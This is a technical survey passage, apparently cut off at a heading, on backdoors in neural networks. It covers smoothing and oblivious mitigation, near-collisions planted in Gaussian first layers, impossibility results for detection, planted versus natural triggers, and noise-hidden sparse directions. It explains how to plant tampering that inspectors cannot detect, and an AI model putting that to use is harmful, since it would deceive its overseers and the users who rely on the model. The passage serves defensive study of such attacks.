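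$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(y)|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\| .$$

This holds for every $h$, even if someone designed it maliciously. A trigger that moves the input by much less than $\sigma$ can hardly change the output.

Using $\tilde h$ instead of $h$ can reduce accuracy. If the true function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region, the average error of $\tilde h$ is at most that of $h$ plus $2L\sigma\sqrt d$. The client can measure the actual loss of accuracy on test data, so they would at least notice a bad choice of $\sigma$.

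At realistic sizes the guarantee is weak. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with $L=d^{-3/4}$ and $\sigma=\varepsilon d^{1/4}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the network's original average error. For $d=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the error may triple to 0.15, and the output is guaranteed to change by less than 0.25 only for shifts shorter than about 0.03. Covering a shift of length 1 with the same $\varepsilon$ would require $d$ to be about 9 billion. Replacing the inequality's constant, $e\sqrt2\approx3.8$, with the best possible one, about 0.8, would still leave the required $d$ at about 17 million.

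Smoothing is useless for the cosine network because noise of 0.005 per coordinate shrinks every honest feature to less than 1% of its size, while the planted shift has length 20. More generally, a trainer who knows $\sigma$ can plan for larger shifts.

Smoothing also doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is right. A trainer who wants a wrong decision for one person can corrupt the network's outputs throughout a neighborhood of that person's data, so that the smoothed output is stable but wrong. In high dimensions, such a neighborhood can contain so little of the ordinary data that overall accuracy hardly changes.

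#### Removing a backdoor unseen

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to smoothing and proposes another method. The method queries the suspect network at random points from the whole population of inputs, where the network is mostly right, and uses its outputs there to compute the answer for the input of interest. The idea comes from a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs.

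Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. We can still compute $x+y$ reliably without finding out which inputs it gets wrong. We draw a random number $u$, have the program calculate $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then have it add the two results. All three steps succeed about 61% of the time. If we repeat this 101 times with fresh values of $u$ and take the most common answer, we are wrong at most about 1% of the time, even if the program fails when it computes $x+y$ directly.

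Many different networks fit the same data well, and a tampering trainer picks one of them with bad intent. The defender uses a *mitigator*, a procedure that replaces the suspect network with another and aims to remove the influence of the trainer's choices. For every suspect network whose error is below some limit, the distribution of the mitigator's output must be close to one that depends only on the true data. The defender can check the error on labeled examples, and the only assumption they have to trust concerns the true labels, which the trainer doesn't control.

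The strongest result applies to inputs made of $n$ random bits, written as $+1$ and $-1$. Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. Suppose every weight in the true function is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size, up to a little noise. If the suspect network is accurate enough, each weight in its parity sum is within $\tau/3$ of the true one. Its weights are then at most $\tau/3$ in size where the true weight is zero, and at least $2\tau/3$ everywhere else.

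The Goldreich-Levin algorithm can find all the large weights by querying the network, and it finds the same list of parities whatever the trainer did. The mitigator then discards the network's weights and estimates new ones from fresh labeled data. The resulting network is within a negligible total variation distance of a clean one, so the procedure removes every kind of backdoor, even one planted by an opponent with unlimited computing power.

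The accuracy requirement is strict. For yes-or-no labels, the suspect network's error rate may be at most $(\tau/12)^2$, so with $\tau=0.1$ the network must be right on at least 99.993% of inputs. In return, the defender gains speed. For decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$, the mitigator runs in polynomial time, while theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples alone.

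Another mitigator handles true functions that are nearly linear, with inputs spread evenly over a convex region. To get the answer at a point $x^*$, it draws two random points on a straight line with $x^*$, each uniformly distributed over the region when taken alone. It queries the network at both, extends the line through the two outputs to $x^*$, and takes the median over many repetitions. Except with negligible probability, the result is within $\delta$ of the clean answer for every $x^*$, including one the trainer has chosen. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs, and the mitigator needs no labeled data.

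Here too the network has to be very accurate, because in high dimensions the two random points are usually much closer to each other than to $x^*$, and extending the line to $x^*$ magnifies the network's errors. The guarantee requires the network to be within $\delta/(20n)$ of the truth on most inputs. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error can be at most $5\times10^{-7}$. If the noise in the true labels is harmless and the mitigator may use some labeled data, a more elaborate version magnifies errors by about $n^{9/10}$ instead of $n$ and prevents the trainer from biasing the average answer. For polynomials of degree $D$, the factor grows to order $(nD^2)^D$.

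Mitigation requires some structure in the true labels. If they follow no pattern, the network's answers at other points give no information about the answer at $x^*$, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a black-box mitigator then does no better than learning from scratch. The bank would need to know how its applicants' data are distributed and that the correct loan decisions are close to a function of one of these simple kinds. It would then have a guarantee against backdoors that no efficient test can find. Few real classification problems are known to be that simple, and few networks are accurate to one part in a million.

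## Changes to a network that no test can detect

At ICML 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues presented a method of tampering that leaves almost no evidence even for an exhaustive search, unlike tampering with random-feature networks. It applies to deep networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a fixed Gaussian random matrix, with $n$ inputs and a much smaller number $m$ of outputs. The distributions of tampered and untampered networks are only about $\sqrt{m/n}$ apart in total variation distance. Yet the trainer of a tampered network knows pairs of distant inputs with nearly equal outputs, and nobody else can find such pairs efficiently if standard lattice problems are hard.

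### Three conditions on the network

The theorem covers networks of the form $M(x)=g(Ax)$, where $A$ is the first layer and $g$ is everything after it.

- The matrix $A$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns of independent $N(0,1)$ entries, and training never changes it.
- The function $g$ is *bi-Lipschitz*, which means that the distance between $g(u)$ and $g(v)$ always lies between $a$ and $b$ times the distance between $u$ and $v$, for some positive constants $a$ and $b$. The ratio $b/a$ is the *distortion* of $g$.
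- The inputs are lists of whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random Gaussian matrices are a standard tool for compressing data. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, they approximately preserve the distances between points in any set chosen in advance, unless the set is exponentially large in $m$.

The condition on $g$ is more restrictive. An ordinary ReLU violates it because it turns all negative values into zero, so Bogdanov and colleagues use a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant such as 0.01. Later layers can't reduce the number of units either, because a layer that did so would give some distinct vectors the same output. This rules out most classifiers, which end in a handful of classes, but allows networks that compute *embeddings*, long vectors that represent the input for later use. Within these limits $g$ can have many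 layers, and training can adjust all of them.

### Near-collisions in honest matrices

Let $z$ be a vector of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The inputs $x$ and $x+z$ differ in every coordinate, and after the first layer they differ by $Az$. If $Az$ is tiny, the network gives them nearly equal outputs for every $x$.

For a typical $z$, each of the $m$ coordinates of $Az$ is about $\sqrt n$ in size. We are looking for the rare $z$ for which every coordinate is at most $\kappa\sqrt n$, with $\kappa$ very small. A standard Gaussian number lies within $\kappa$ of zero with probability about $0.8\kappa$, so the expected number of such sign vectors in an honest matrix is about

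$$2^n\,(0.8\,\kappa)^m .$$

This number is large until $\kappa$ falls to about $2^{-n/m}$. For example, when $n=10{,}000$, $m=100$ and $\kappa=2\cdot2^{-100}$ (about $1.6\times10^{-30}$), a random sign vector gives coordinates of around 100 in absolute value. An honest matrix still has about $2\times10^{20}$ sign vectors for which every coordinate is below $2\times10^{-28}$ in absolute value, but only because there are $2^{10{,}000}$ candidates.

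Finding one is much harder. A good fast method goes through the columns of $A$ in order and gives each the sign that keeps the running total shortest. In the example, the total ends up with a length of about 63 (6 per coordinate), compared with 1,000 for random signs. In *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) extended this method to vectors with larger whole-number entries. They conjecture that no algorithm that must fix each entry before seeing the next column can do substantially better.

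If the lattice assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can make every coordinate much smaller than 1. Nobody knows whether one could reach a bound between about 1 and 6, but vectors exist with coordinates smaller by a factor of more than $10^{27}$. The underlying reduction comes from Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (2025). Their proof requires $n$ to grow much faster than $m$ and leaves the case of a fixed ratio $n/m$ open.

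### Why planting barely changes the distribution

Under the null distribution $Q$, the matrix $A$ is Gaussian. Under the planted distribution $P$, $z$ is a uniformly random sign vector, and $A$ is Gaussian conditioned on every coordinate of $Az$ being at most $\kappa\sqrt n$.

Let $N(A)$ be the number of sign vectors that meet this condition for a given matrix. Any of them could have been the secret, so a matrix with twice as many is twice as likely to arise under $P$, relative to $Q$. The likelihood ratio is therefore

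$$L(A)=\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb E_Q N}.$$

If every matrix had the same number $N$ of these vectors, $P$ and $Q$ would be identical. The total variation distance is at most half the standard deviation of $L$, so we only need to know how much $N$ varies from one honest matrix to another.

To find the variance, we count pairs. If two sign vectors $x$ and $y$ have overlap $\rho=\langle x,y\rangle/n$, their products with a row of $A$ have correlation $\rho$. For small $\kappa$, this raises the probability that both products are tiny by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ per row, or $(1-\rho^2)^{-m/2}$ for the whole matrix. Two random sign vectors have an overlap of around $1/\sqrt n$, and averaging over all pairs gives

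$$\frac{\mathbb E_Q N^2}{(\mathbb E_Q N)^2}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-m/n}}\approx 1+\frac{m}{2n}.$$

The standard deviation of $L$ is thus about $\sqrt{m/2n}$, so the total variation distance is at most about 0.035 when $n/m=100$. Almost all the variation comes from pairs of sign vectors that are nearly perpendicular. Very similar sign vectors are strongly correlated, but there are too few such pairs to matter as long as $N$ is typically large.

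The published bound is $\sqrt{(m/n)\log(n/m)}$ up to an unspecified constant. When $n/m = 100$, this expression equals 0.21, compared with 0.1 without the logarithm. The logarithm appears because the proof uses one cruder inequality for all but the most extreme overlaps.

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that a simple test, which adds up the squares of the weights, comes close to this limit. Each planted row is almost perpendicular to $z$, so it varies freely in only $n-1$ directions, and the squares of its entries add up to about $n-1$ on average instead of $n$. In the example, the total for the whole matrix averages 1,000,000 if the matrix is honest and 999,900 if it is tampered with, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. This difference of 0.07 standard deviations gives the test an advantage of 0.028. The sum takes a fraction of a second to compute, and the test does nearly as well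 as a search through all $2^{10{,}000}$ sign vectors.

As in sparse PCA, the evidence adds up over many samples. For 3,200 networks, either all honest or all tampered, the combined shift would be 4 standard deviations. If the ratio $n/m$ is fixed, the advantage doesn't shrink as the network grows, so the theorem requires the ratio to increase.

Much of this evidence comes from the entries being Gaussian. If they were random signs, the sum of their squares would be the same in every matrix. In *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) derived the distribution of $L$ for random signs when the matrix is large and the ratio is fixed. At a ratio of 100, their formula gives a total variation distance of only about 0.002.

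### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues define *backdoor strength*, the measure by which the cosine network's key gives no advantage, as

$$\frac{\min\ \|M(x')-M(x)\|\ \text{ over pairs that a fast outsider can find}}{\max\ \|M(x+z)-M(x)\|\ \text{ over all inputs } x}.$$

The outsider has the complete network and may choose any two distinct inputs in the allowed range. A strength above 1 means the trainer's worst pair is closer together than the best pair anyone else can find.

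Without the secret, no fast algorithm can bring two outputs much closer than $a$, up to a small power of $m$. With it, the distance is at most $b\sqrt m\,\kappa\sqrt n$. Dividing one by the other and setting $\kappa$ to about $2^{-n/m}$ gives a strength of at least the order of

$$\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt n\;m^{1/2+\varepsilon}}$$

for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$.

The argument so far is incomplete because the lattice assumption concerns honest matrices, and the outsider has a tampered one. A total variation distance of 0.03 would still allow a fast algorithm to succeed on 3% of tampered networks and on no honest ones. The proof rules this out by using the variance of $L$ to show that an algorithm that succeeds on tampered networks with probability $p$ must succeed on honest ones with probability at least about $p^2$. An algorithm that succeeded on 1% of tampered networks would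 therefore succeed on at least about 1 in 10,000 honest ones, which would also violate the assumption.

The table shows how the ratio $n/m$ affects both sides of the trade-off.

| $n/m$ | $\sqrt{m/n}$ | Advantage from summing squares | $2^{n/m}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 | $10^{30}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.009 | $10^{301}$ |

More compression makes the tampering both harder to detect and more powerful, but it makes the network, which can use only $m$ numbers per input, less useful.

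The divisors can be large. For $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, dividing $2^{100}$ by $\sqrt{nm}$ gives about $10^{27}$. Each leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 can multiply the distortion by 100, so after 14 layers the theorem guarantees nothing. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual distortion may be much smaller.

The theorem assumes that the weights have as many digits as necessary, so rounding is probably a tighter limit in practice. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits. Rounding all 10,000 weights of a row changes the row's product with $z$ by a few millionths, far more than $10^{-28}$, and would reduce the strength in the example to roughly a million.

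### Finding the secret without detecting the tampering

In the random-feature networks of 2022, the hard problem is detection. Here, detection is impossible because there is not enough evidence, and the hard problem is finding a suitable $z$.

An inspector with unlimited computing time could list all the suitable sign vectors. In the example, the list would have about $2\times10^{20}$ entries whether or not anyone had tampered with the network, and nothing would distinguish the trainer's vector from the others. Recovering a suitable vector therefore doesn't show that anyone tampered with the network.

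The tampering lies more in what the trainer knows about the network than in what the network contains. Every honestly trained network of this kind has the same weakness, which an outsider with enough computing power could exploit, so it is odd to ask whether a particular network is clean.

An observer with ordinary computers who sees $z$ has strong evidence of tampering, because nobody could have computed $z$ from the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a benign use, in which a trainer reveals $z$ to prove that they made the network. Anyone can check the proof by comparing the network's outputs at the inputs $0$ and $z$.

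Inspection can't protect a client here, but supplying the random numbers for the first layer still does.

### Stronger tampering that only slow tests might detect

The theorem holds only down to $\kappa\approx2^{-n/m}$ because natural sign vectors abruptly stop occurring below that value. Lowering $\kappa$ in the example from $1.6\times10^{-30}$ to $10^{-31}$ reduces their expected number from $2\times10^{20}$ to less than $10^{-99}$. At the lower value, a matrix with such a vector has almost certainly been tampered with, and exhaustive search would reveal it. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that all fast tests would still fail, but they leave this open. If all fast tests do fail, a trainer could plant a much stronger backdoor, hidden only by the inspector's limited computing time.

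Low-degree polynomials give some evidence for this. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, studied Gaussian samples with unusually low variance along a hidden sign vector. If the rows of $A$ are the samples, their problem is nearly the same as this one. They proved that with fewer samples than dimensions, the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to a degree of almost $n/\log n$. By the usual rule, reliable detection would take nearly exponential time.

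However, their result requires the variance along the hidden vector to be a fixed fraction of the normal variance. With a fraction of 1%, the coordinates of $Az$ are a tenth of their usual size, which is far larger than $10^{-31}$. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) proved that lattice reduction quickly finds $z$ when $Az$ is exactly zero, and noted that it also works when the relation is exponentially close to exact. A trainer who made $\kappa$ too small would therefore expose the secret to a known fast algorithm, but the range between these two cases is uncertain.

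Small experiments by Bogdanov and colleagues show roughly where lattice reduction stops working. They used matrices with up to 50 columns and three tenths as many rows. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm failed to find the planted vector whenever $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$, where $m$ is the number of rows. For 15 rows and 50 columns, this threshold is $10^{-5}$, while sign vectors occur naturally only down to a $\kappa$ of about 0.1. Between these values, exhaustive search detects the tampering but this algorithm doesn't. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make the algorithm fail on larger matrices, but an inspector could use more precise arithmetic if the weights have enough digits.

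They also planted vectors in matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows, and ran three other fast algorithms on them. On their scale, the planted vectors gave lengths of $Az$ between $1.6\times10^{-10}$ and $3.3\times10^{-10}$. The shortest lengths the algorithms found were 0.03, 0.09 and 0.13, which are 200 to 400 million times larger. These tests belong to the open case, because an honest matrix of any of these sizes has a sign vector that makes $Az$ this short with probability below $10^{-60}$. The tests show that a few natural methods fail to find the planted vector, which is weaker than showing that no fast test can detect that one was planted.

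To check detectability, they applied a standard normality test to each row of a tampered 30-row matrix, and every row passed. This is weak evidence that the tampering is undetectable, because the test measures the shape of each row's histogram, while the planted relation depends on how the entries combine. Adding up the squares would have given an advantage of about 0.15 at that size.

### A secret that does not choose the output

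To show that the conditions allow a working network, Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing. Its first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A linear classifier applied to the network's embeddings classified about 89% of test images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. In the tampered version, the embeddings of an ankle boot picture and the same picture with a multiple of $z$ added were much closer than the embeddings of two different ankle boots.

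The ratio $n/m$ is only 3 here, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee. Even before accounting for distortion by the later layers, the formula gives a strength of about $8/450$, far below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues did not estimate the total variation distance for this network, but if $\kappa$ is small, a test that sums the squares has an advantage of about 0.16.

In the demonstration, adding the secret $z$ changes the input everywhere but leaves the network's output almost exactly as it was. A trigger in the usual sense makes the network give an output that the trigger's owner wants. In the bank example, an applicant whose loan the network would reject can't use $z$ to get it approved. They can only submit a different application that gets the same score.

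This could still cause harm where a system relies on different inputs having different embeddings, for instance to detect altered pictures. But the change is always a multiple of one random-looking pattern, so the holder can't turn a boot into a shirt without changing the embedding. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer can hide control over the output equally well.

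## What a trained network should be compared with

The theorems about random-feature networks and compressed inputs assume that training does not change the first layer. When training changes every layer, the null distribution has no known formula. An inspector could sample from it by rerunning the training, but that requires the original data, the original code and a lot of computing time. Two honest trainers may use different data, stop at different times or start from different pre-trained weights, so a test calibrated on one trainer's networks may raise false alarms on the other's.

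### Why large eigenvalues are normal in trained weights

For a matrix with independent random entries, theorists know the null distribution very well. Consider a 512 × 512 layer whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues of its sample covariance matrix fill the interval from 0 to 4. A planted direction of strength $\theta=3$ pushes one eigenvalue to about 5.3, while the largest null eigenvalue varies by only about 0.05 from one matrix to the next. An inspector who finds an eigenvalue of 5.3 can be practically certain that the entries were not independent.

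This conclusion is correct but useless for a trained layer, because ordinary training also makes the entries dependent. *SETOL* (2025) explains that adding some correlations to a random matrix produces a few large eigenvalues and leaves the shape of the rest of the spectrum unchanged. A planted direction has the same effect. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reviews Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's argument that weight matrices "learn" the correlations in the training data. A large eigenvalue may therefore come from an ordinary feature, such as one the network uses to recognize trucks.

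Many trained layers are even further from the random law. According to *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), the density of their large eigenvalues often falls off as a power law, $1/\lambda^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 5. For $\alpha=3$, if 100 eigenvalues exceed some value, about 25 exceed twice that value and about one exceeds ten times that value. Such a spectrum has no upper edge above which a planted eigenvalue would stand out. This doesn't show up in a histogram of the individual weights, because the weights themselves are not heavy-tailed (*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, 2025).

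One can still use the random law by treating a trained matrix as the sum of a random part and a structured part. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) does this to decide how many weights to prune from a network, but presents the split as a modeling device, not as a fact about trained networks. An inspector can't assume that removing a few learned directions will leave only noise, because the structured part may be complicated. *Asymptotic behavior of eigenvalues of large rank perturbations of large random matrices* (Afanasiev, Berlyand and Kiyashko, 2025) analyzes the case in which the structured part has full rank and the number of outlying eigenvalues grows with the size of the matrix.

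Another substitute doesn't require a second network. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) randomizes the weights within a layer and compares the resulting eigenvalues with the Marchenko–Pastur law to look for signs of overfitting. This null is too simple for finding planted behaviors because randomizing destroys the learned structure along with any planted structure. A test that compared a layer with its randomized version would therefore flag every network that had learned anything.

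### No detector works against every backdoor

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) studies what an inspector can achieve without knowing how the attacker changed the data. In its setting, someone trains a network on $N$ examples. In honest training, every example comes from a clean distribution $D_0$. In dishonest training, each example instead comes, with probability $\gamma$, from a distribution $D_b$ that the attacker chose. The inspector receives the network and some additional clean examples.

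The detector's *risk* is the average of its false-alarm and miss probabilities, so guessing has a risk of ½. A detector is *α-error* if its risk is at most $\alpha$ for every pair $(D_0,D_b)$ in an allowed set. That set has to exclude nearly identical pairs, so Pichler and colleagues require a total variation distance of at least $1-\beta$. With $\beta=0.001$, the distributions of clean and poisoned examples hardly overlap, so detection seems easy.

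Yet they prove that detection is impossible even for an inspector who sees the whole training set and knows $D_0$ exactly. If an example can take infinitely many values, every detector has a worst-case risk of ½. If there are $K$ possible values and $K$ is large, the inspector needs at least about

$$N\approx\sqrt{\beta K\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. Let $D_0$ be uniform over all $K$ values, and suppose the attacker secretly picks $\beta K$ of them at random and draws the poisoned examples from that list. Until the training set is large enough for values from the list to repeat, it looks exactly like a sample from $D_0$. For $K=10^{12}$ and $\beta=0.001$, the list has a billion values, and the inspector needs about 40,000 examples to reduce the risk to 10%. Pictures have far more possible values, and for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color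 images, the bound is $10^{3697}$ examples. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, it is about 10.

Unlimited computing time doesn't help below the bound, so this is not a statistical-computational gap. The theorem also covers poisoning that an inspector needn't worry about, because it requires the poisoned data to differ from the clean data but doesn't require the network to end up with a working backdoor. In the proof, the poisoned training set looks like an ordinary sample to anyone without the list, and it is unclear what control the attacker gains over the network. The theorem therefore rules out a detector for all conceivable poisoning, but there could still be a detector for all poisoning that produces a working backdoor.

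Pichler and colleagues give a small example in which the attacker gains control. Their detector checks whether 150 two-dimensional examples have the right distribution along one fixed direction. An attacker who knows the direction can poison half the examples without changing that distribution. This changes the classifier's decisions, but the check finds nothing unusual ($p=0.24$).

Their positive result is for data with few possible values. The detector counts how often each value occurs and outputs "planted" if the observed frequencies are further than $\gamma(1-\beta)/2$ from $D_0$ in total variation distance. Its risk is below $\alpha$ as soon as

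$$2K\exp\!\left(-\frac{2N\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}{K^2}\right)<\alpha .$$

With 100 possible values, 10% poisoned examples, $\beta=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.1$, this takes about 3.8 million examples. The detector also needs the training data, so the result doesn't help someone who has only the network.

An inspector who also knew $D_b$ could use the likelihood ratio. Pichler and colleagues prove that an inspector with the training set and enough clean examples can do almost as well without knowing either distribution, if an algorithm can learn to recognize out-of-distribution data for all the allowed pairs of distributions. The impossibility theorem shows that this condition fails when the set of allowed pairs is too broad.

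They conclude that detectors have to be *adversary-aware*, meaning they must rely on specific assumptions about the clean data or the attacker's strategy. In the formal setting, such assumptions shrink the set of allowed pairs. Knowing the attacker's general method is not always enough. In the birthday argument, an inspector who knew everything except the secret list would still fail.

Pichler and colleagues also criticize the experimental literature because almost all the defenses they looked at had been tested only on backdoored models, with no false-alarm rate for clean ones. A detector that flags every network would get a perfect score on such a test.

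### Planted features and natural ones

Even with the training data, it can be hard to say what counts as planted. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on the altered dataset tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they appeared with a hat. But an honest collector could plausibly have produced a dataset in which some cats wear hats.

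Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier work found that deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature, and that every existing defense makes such assumptions, often without stating them. Some defenses assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal activity, others that the trigger is small, and others that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve performance on clean ones. Each defense fails against an attacker who violates its assumption.

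Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average score on examples with a given feature when $k$ of its training examples contain that feature. The feature's strength is $g(k+1)-g(k)$, the effect of one more such example. A successful backdoor has to raise $g$ from a low value at $k=0$ to a high one, so the trigger's strength must be large for some $k$. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the one the attacker chose.

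To measure the strength of features, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how each training example affects each prediction. They then removed the 10% of examples that seemed to belong to the strongest feature and retrained. In one of eight experiments, accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 20% to 85%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. In another, the assumption failed at first because the network had seen so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference. The assumption held when they trained on smaller random subsets.

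The method cleans a dataset well, but it doesn't test whether anyone tampered with the data, because it always removes the highest-scoring examples. In a clean dataset, those would belong to some natural feature. The method also needs the training data, which the recipient of a finished network usually lacks.

Goldwasser and colleagues instead distinguish planted weaknesses from natural ones by who can exploit them. Anyone who finds a natural adversarial example can use it, but their backdoors require a secret key. This definition is sensible, but it depends on what people know, and an inspector can examine only the network. The distinction can also blur, as in the cosine network, where outsiders can do as well as the key's owner.

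### Clean weights plus noise

Two papers from 2026 try to extend the sparse PCA argument to trained image classifiers, and they choose very different null distributions. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary and colleagues start from one fixed clean network. Under their null distribution, some columns of weights near the output receive independent Gaussian noise. Under the planted distribution, the noise in those columns has extra variance along a secret sparse direction. An inspector who subtracts the original weights and divides by the noise level is left with exactly the sparse PCA detection problem. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the advantage of every polynomial-time test tends to zero, even if the test has access to all the weights.

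Eggen and colleagues object that this reference is not a distribution of naturally occurring weights. Honest trainers don't normally add noise to a finished network. A test that only detected the noise would distinguish both the noisy reference and the tampered networks from ordinary networks, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a test.

Choudhary and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that whether a network has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs. The noise is small enough that the noisy network classifies inputs as the original does. If the original has no backdoor, neither does the noisy network, and any sound detector must label it clean. A fast detector that does so can't reliably flag the tampered version. On this view, the noisy network serves only as a counterexample, so it doesn't matter whether anyone would ever produce it.

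The reply holds against a detector that must be right about every network, but an inspector mainly needs to be right about the networks people submit. A website for sharing models could reject any network whose last layers look artificially noisy. Its false alarms would affect only honest people who add such noise, and there are probably few of them. This detector would be unsound by Choudhary and colleagues' definition, but it would still keep out the tampered networks. Whether the detector could recognize the noise without the original weights is an open question.

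The claim that noise leaves the classifications unchanged is also only approximately true. Across nine combinations of network type and dataset, the original and noisy networks classified between 97.17% and 99.97% of test images the same way. The noise doesn't seem to create a backdoor, though. The rates at which the two networks assigned images with the attacker's trigger to the target class differed by less than one percentage point.

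An owner who has the original weights can subtract them from the altered ones to expose the noise, which is scaled to the spread of the weights. Comparing outputs alone can also reveal the change, since in the worst case 283 of 10,000 pictures get a different label. If the theorem's conditions hold, the owner still can't tell efficiently whether the noise conceals a secret direction, because the proof already gives the inspector the original weights. But the owner can refuse an altered network without solving that problem.

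Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published detectors on 90 tampered networks and 90 noisy references. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, flagged 30 of the tampered networks and 31 of the references. FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28, and UNICORN flagged 28 and 15. Only UNICORN seems to have distinguished tampered networks from references. Their reported mean advantage of 0.12 slightly overstates the detectors' performance, because it averages absolute differences over groups of ten, and chance alone makes those positive.

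### The hard range at 512 dimensions

The theorem assumes that sparse PCA detection is hard when the direction has $k\le\sqrt d$ nonzero entries and $\theta$ is much smaller than $k\sqrt{\log d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of altered columns. Suppose that $d$ and $m$ are both 512 and $k$ is 22. Then

$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{m}}=22\sqrt{\frac{6.24}{512}}\approx2.4 .$$

But a planted direction can be detected from the largest eigenvalue once $\theta$ exceeds about $\sqrt{d/m}=1$. At $\theta=2.4$, that eigenvalue is about 4.8, compared with 3.95 under the null distribution. A cutoff at 4.2 would flag fewer than one in 1,000 null matrices and miss about one in 1,000 planted ones. The computation takes a fraction of a second.

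Strictly speaking, "much smaller" has no meaning at a single size, since it describes how $\theta$ behaves as $d$ grows. When $k=\sqrt d$, the assumption is false even for growing $d$, because its limit on $\theta$ exceeds the eigenvalue threshold by a factor of $\sqrt{\log d}$. For example, when $m=d$, a signal of strength $(\log d)^{1/4}$ meets the assumption's condition, but the top eigenvalue detects it once $d$ is large enough. In this case the assumption needs the further condition that $\theta$ stay below $\sqrt{d/m}$.

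For slightly sparser directions, the assumption becomes consistent as $d$ grows, but only at very large $d$. The table shows where the stated range ends when $m=d$, which keeps the eigenvalue threshold at 1.

| Dimensions $d$ | End of range for $k=\sqrt d$ | End of range for $k=d^{0.45}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| $10^4$ | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| $10^6$ | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| $10^{15}$ | 5.9 | 1.05 |
| $10^{16}$ | 6.1 | 0.96 |

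With $k=d^{0.45}$, the range contains no easy cases only once $d$ exceeds about $3\times10^{15}$, which is far wider than any layer in use.

There may be no noticeable gap at 512 dimensions. An exhaustive search checks about $5\times10^{44}$ sparse directions, and the highest variance among them would be nearly 2.2 by chance alone. The search therefore needs $\theta$ to be around 1.2, which is no better than the top eigenvalue. A better slow test might detect somewhat weaker signals, but at this size a weak direction is hard to find mostly because the data contain too little evidence of it.

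The networks in the experiments are much further from the theorem. In the 512-dimensional one, Choudhary and colleagues altered about ten columns. For that many columns, the assumption limits the strength $\theta$ to about 17, but they used strengths between roughly 9,000 and 26,000. They point out that the ratio of $\theta$ to $k$ doesn't increase with $d$ across their networks and call this compatible with the asymptotic requirement, but at a fixed size every value of $\theta$ is compatible with an asymptotic requirement.

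At those strengths, someone with the original weights could detect the tampering by adding up the squared differences between the two sets of weights. In units of the noise variance, the sum over ten columns averages 5,120 for noise alone, give or take 100, and the secret direction adds about 90,000 or more on average. The theorem therefore can't explain why the three detectors did so badly. More likely, they tested for the wrong kind of trace.

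Choudhary and colleagues note that even inside the hard range, a fast test's advantage tends to zero at an unknown rate, because the planted clique conjecture doesn't specify one. A fast test could therefore have an advantage of 0.3 at 512 dimensions without contradicting the conjecture.

### A conjecture about untouched weights

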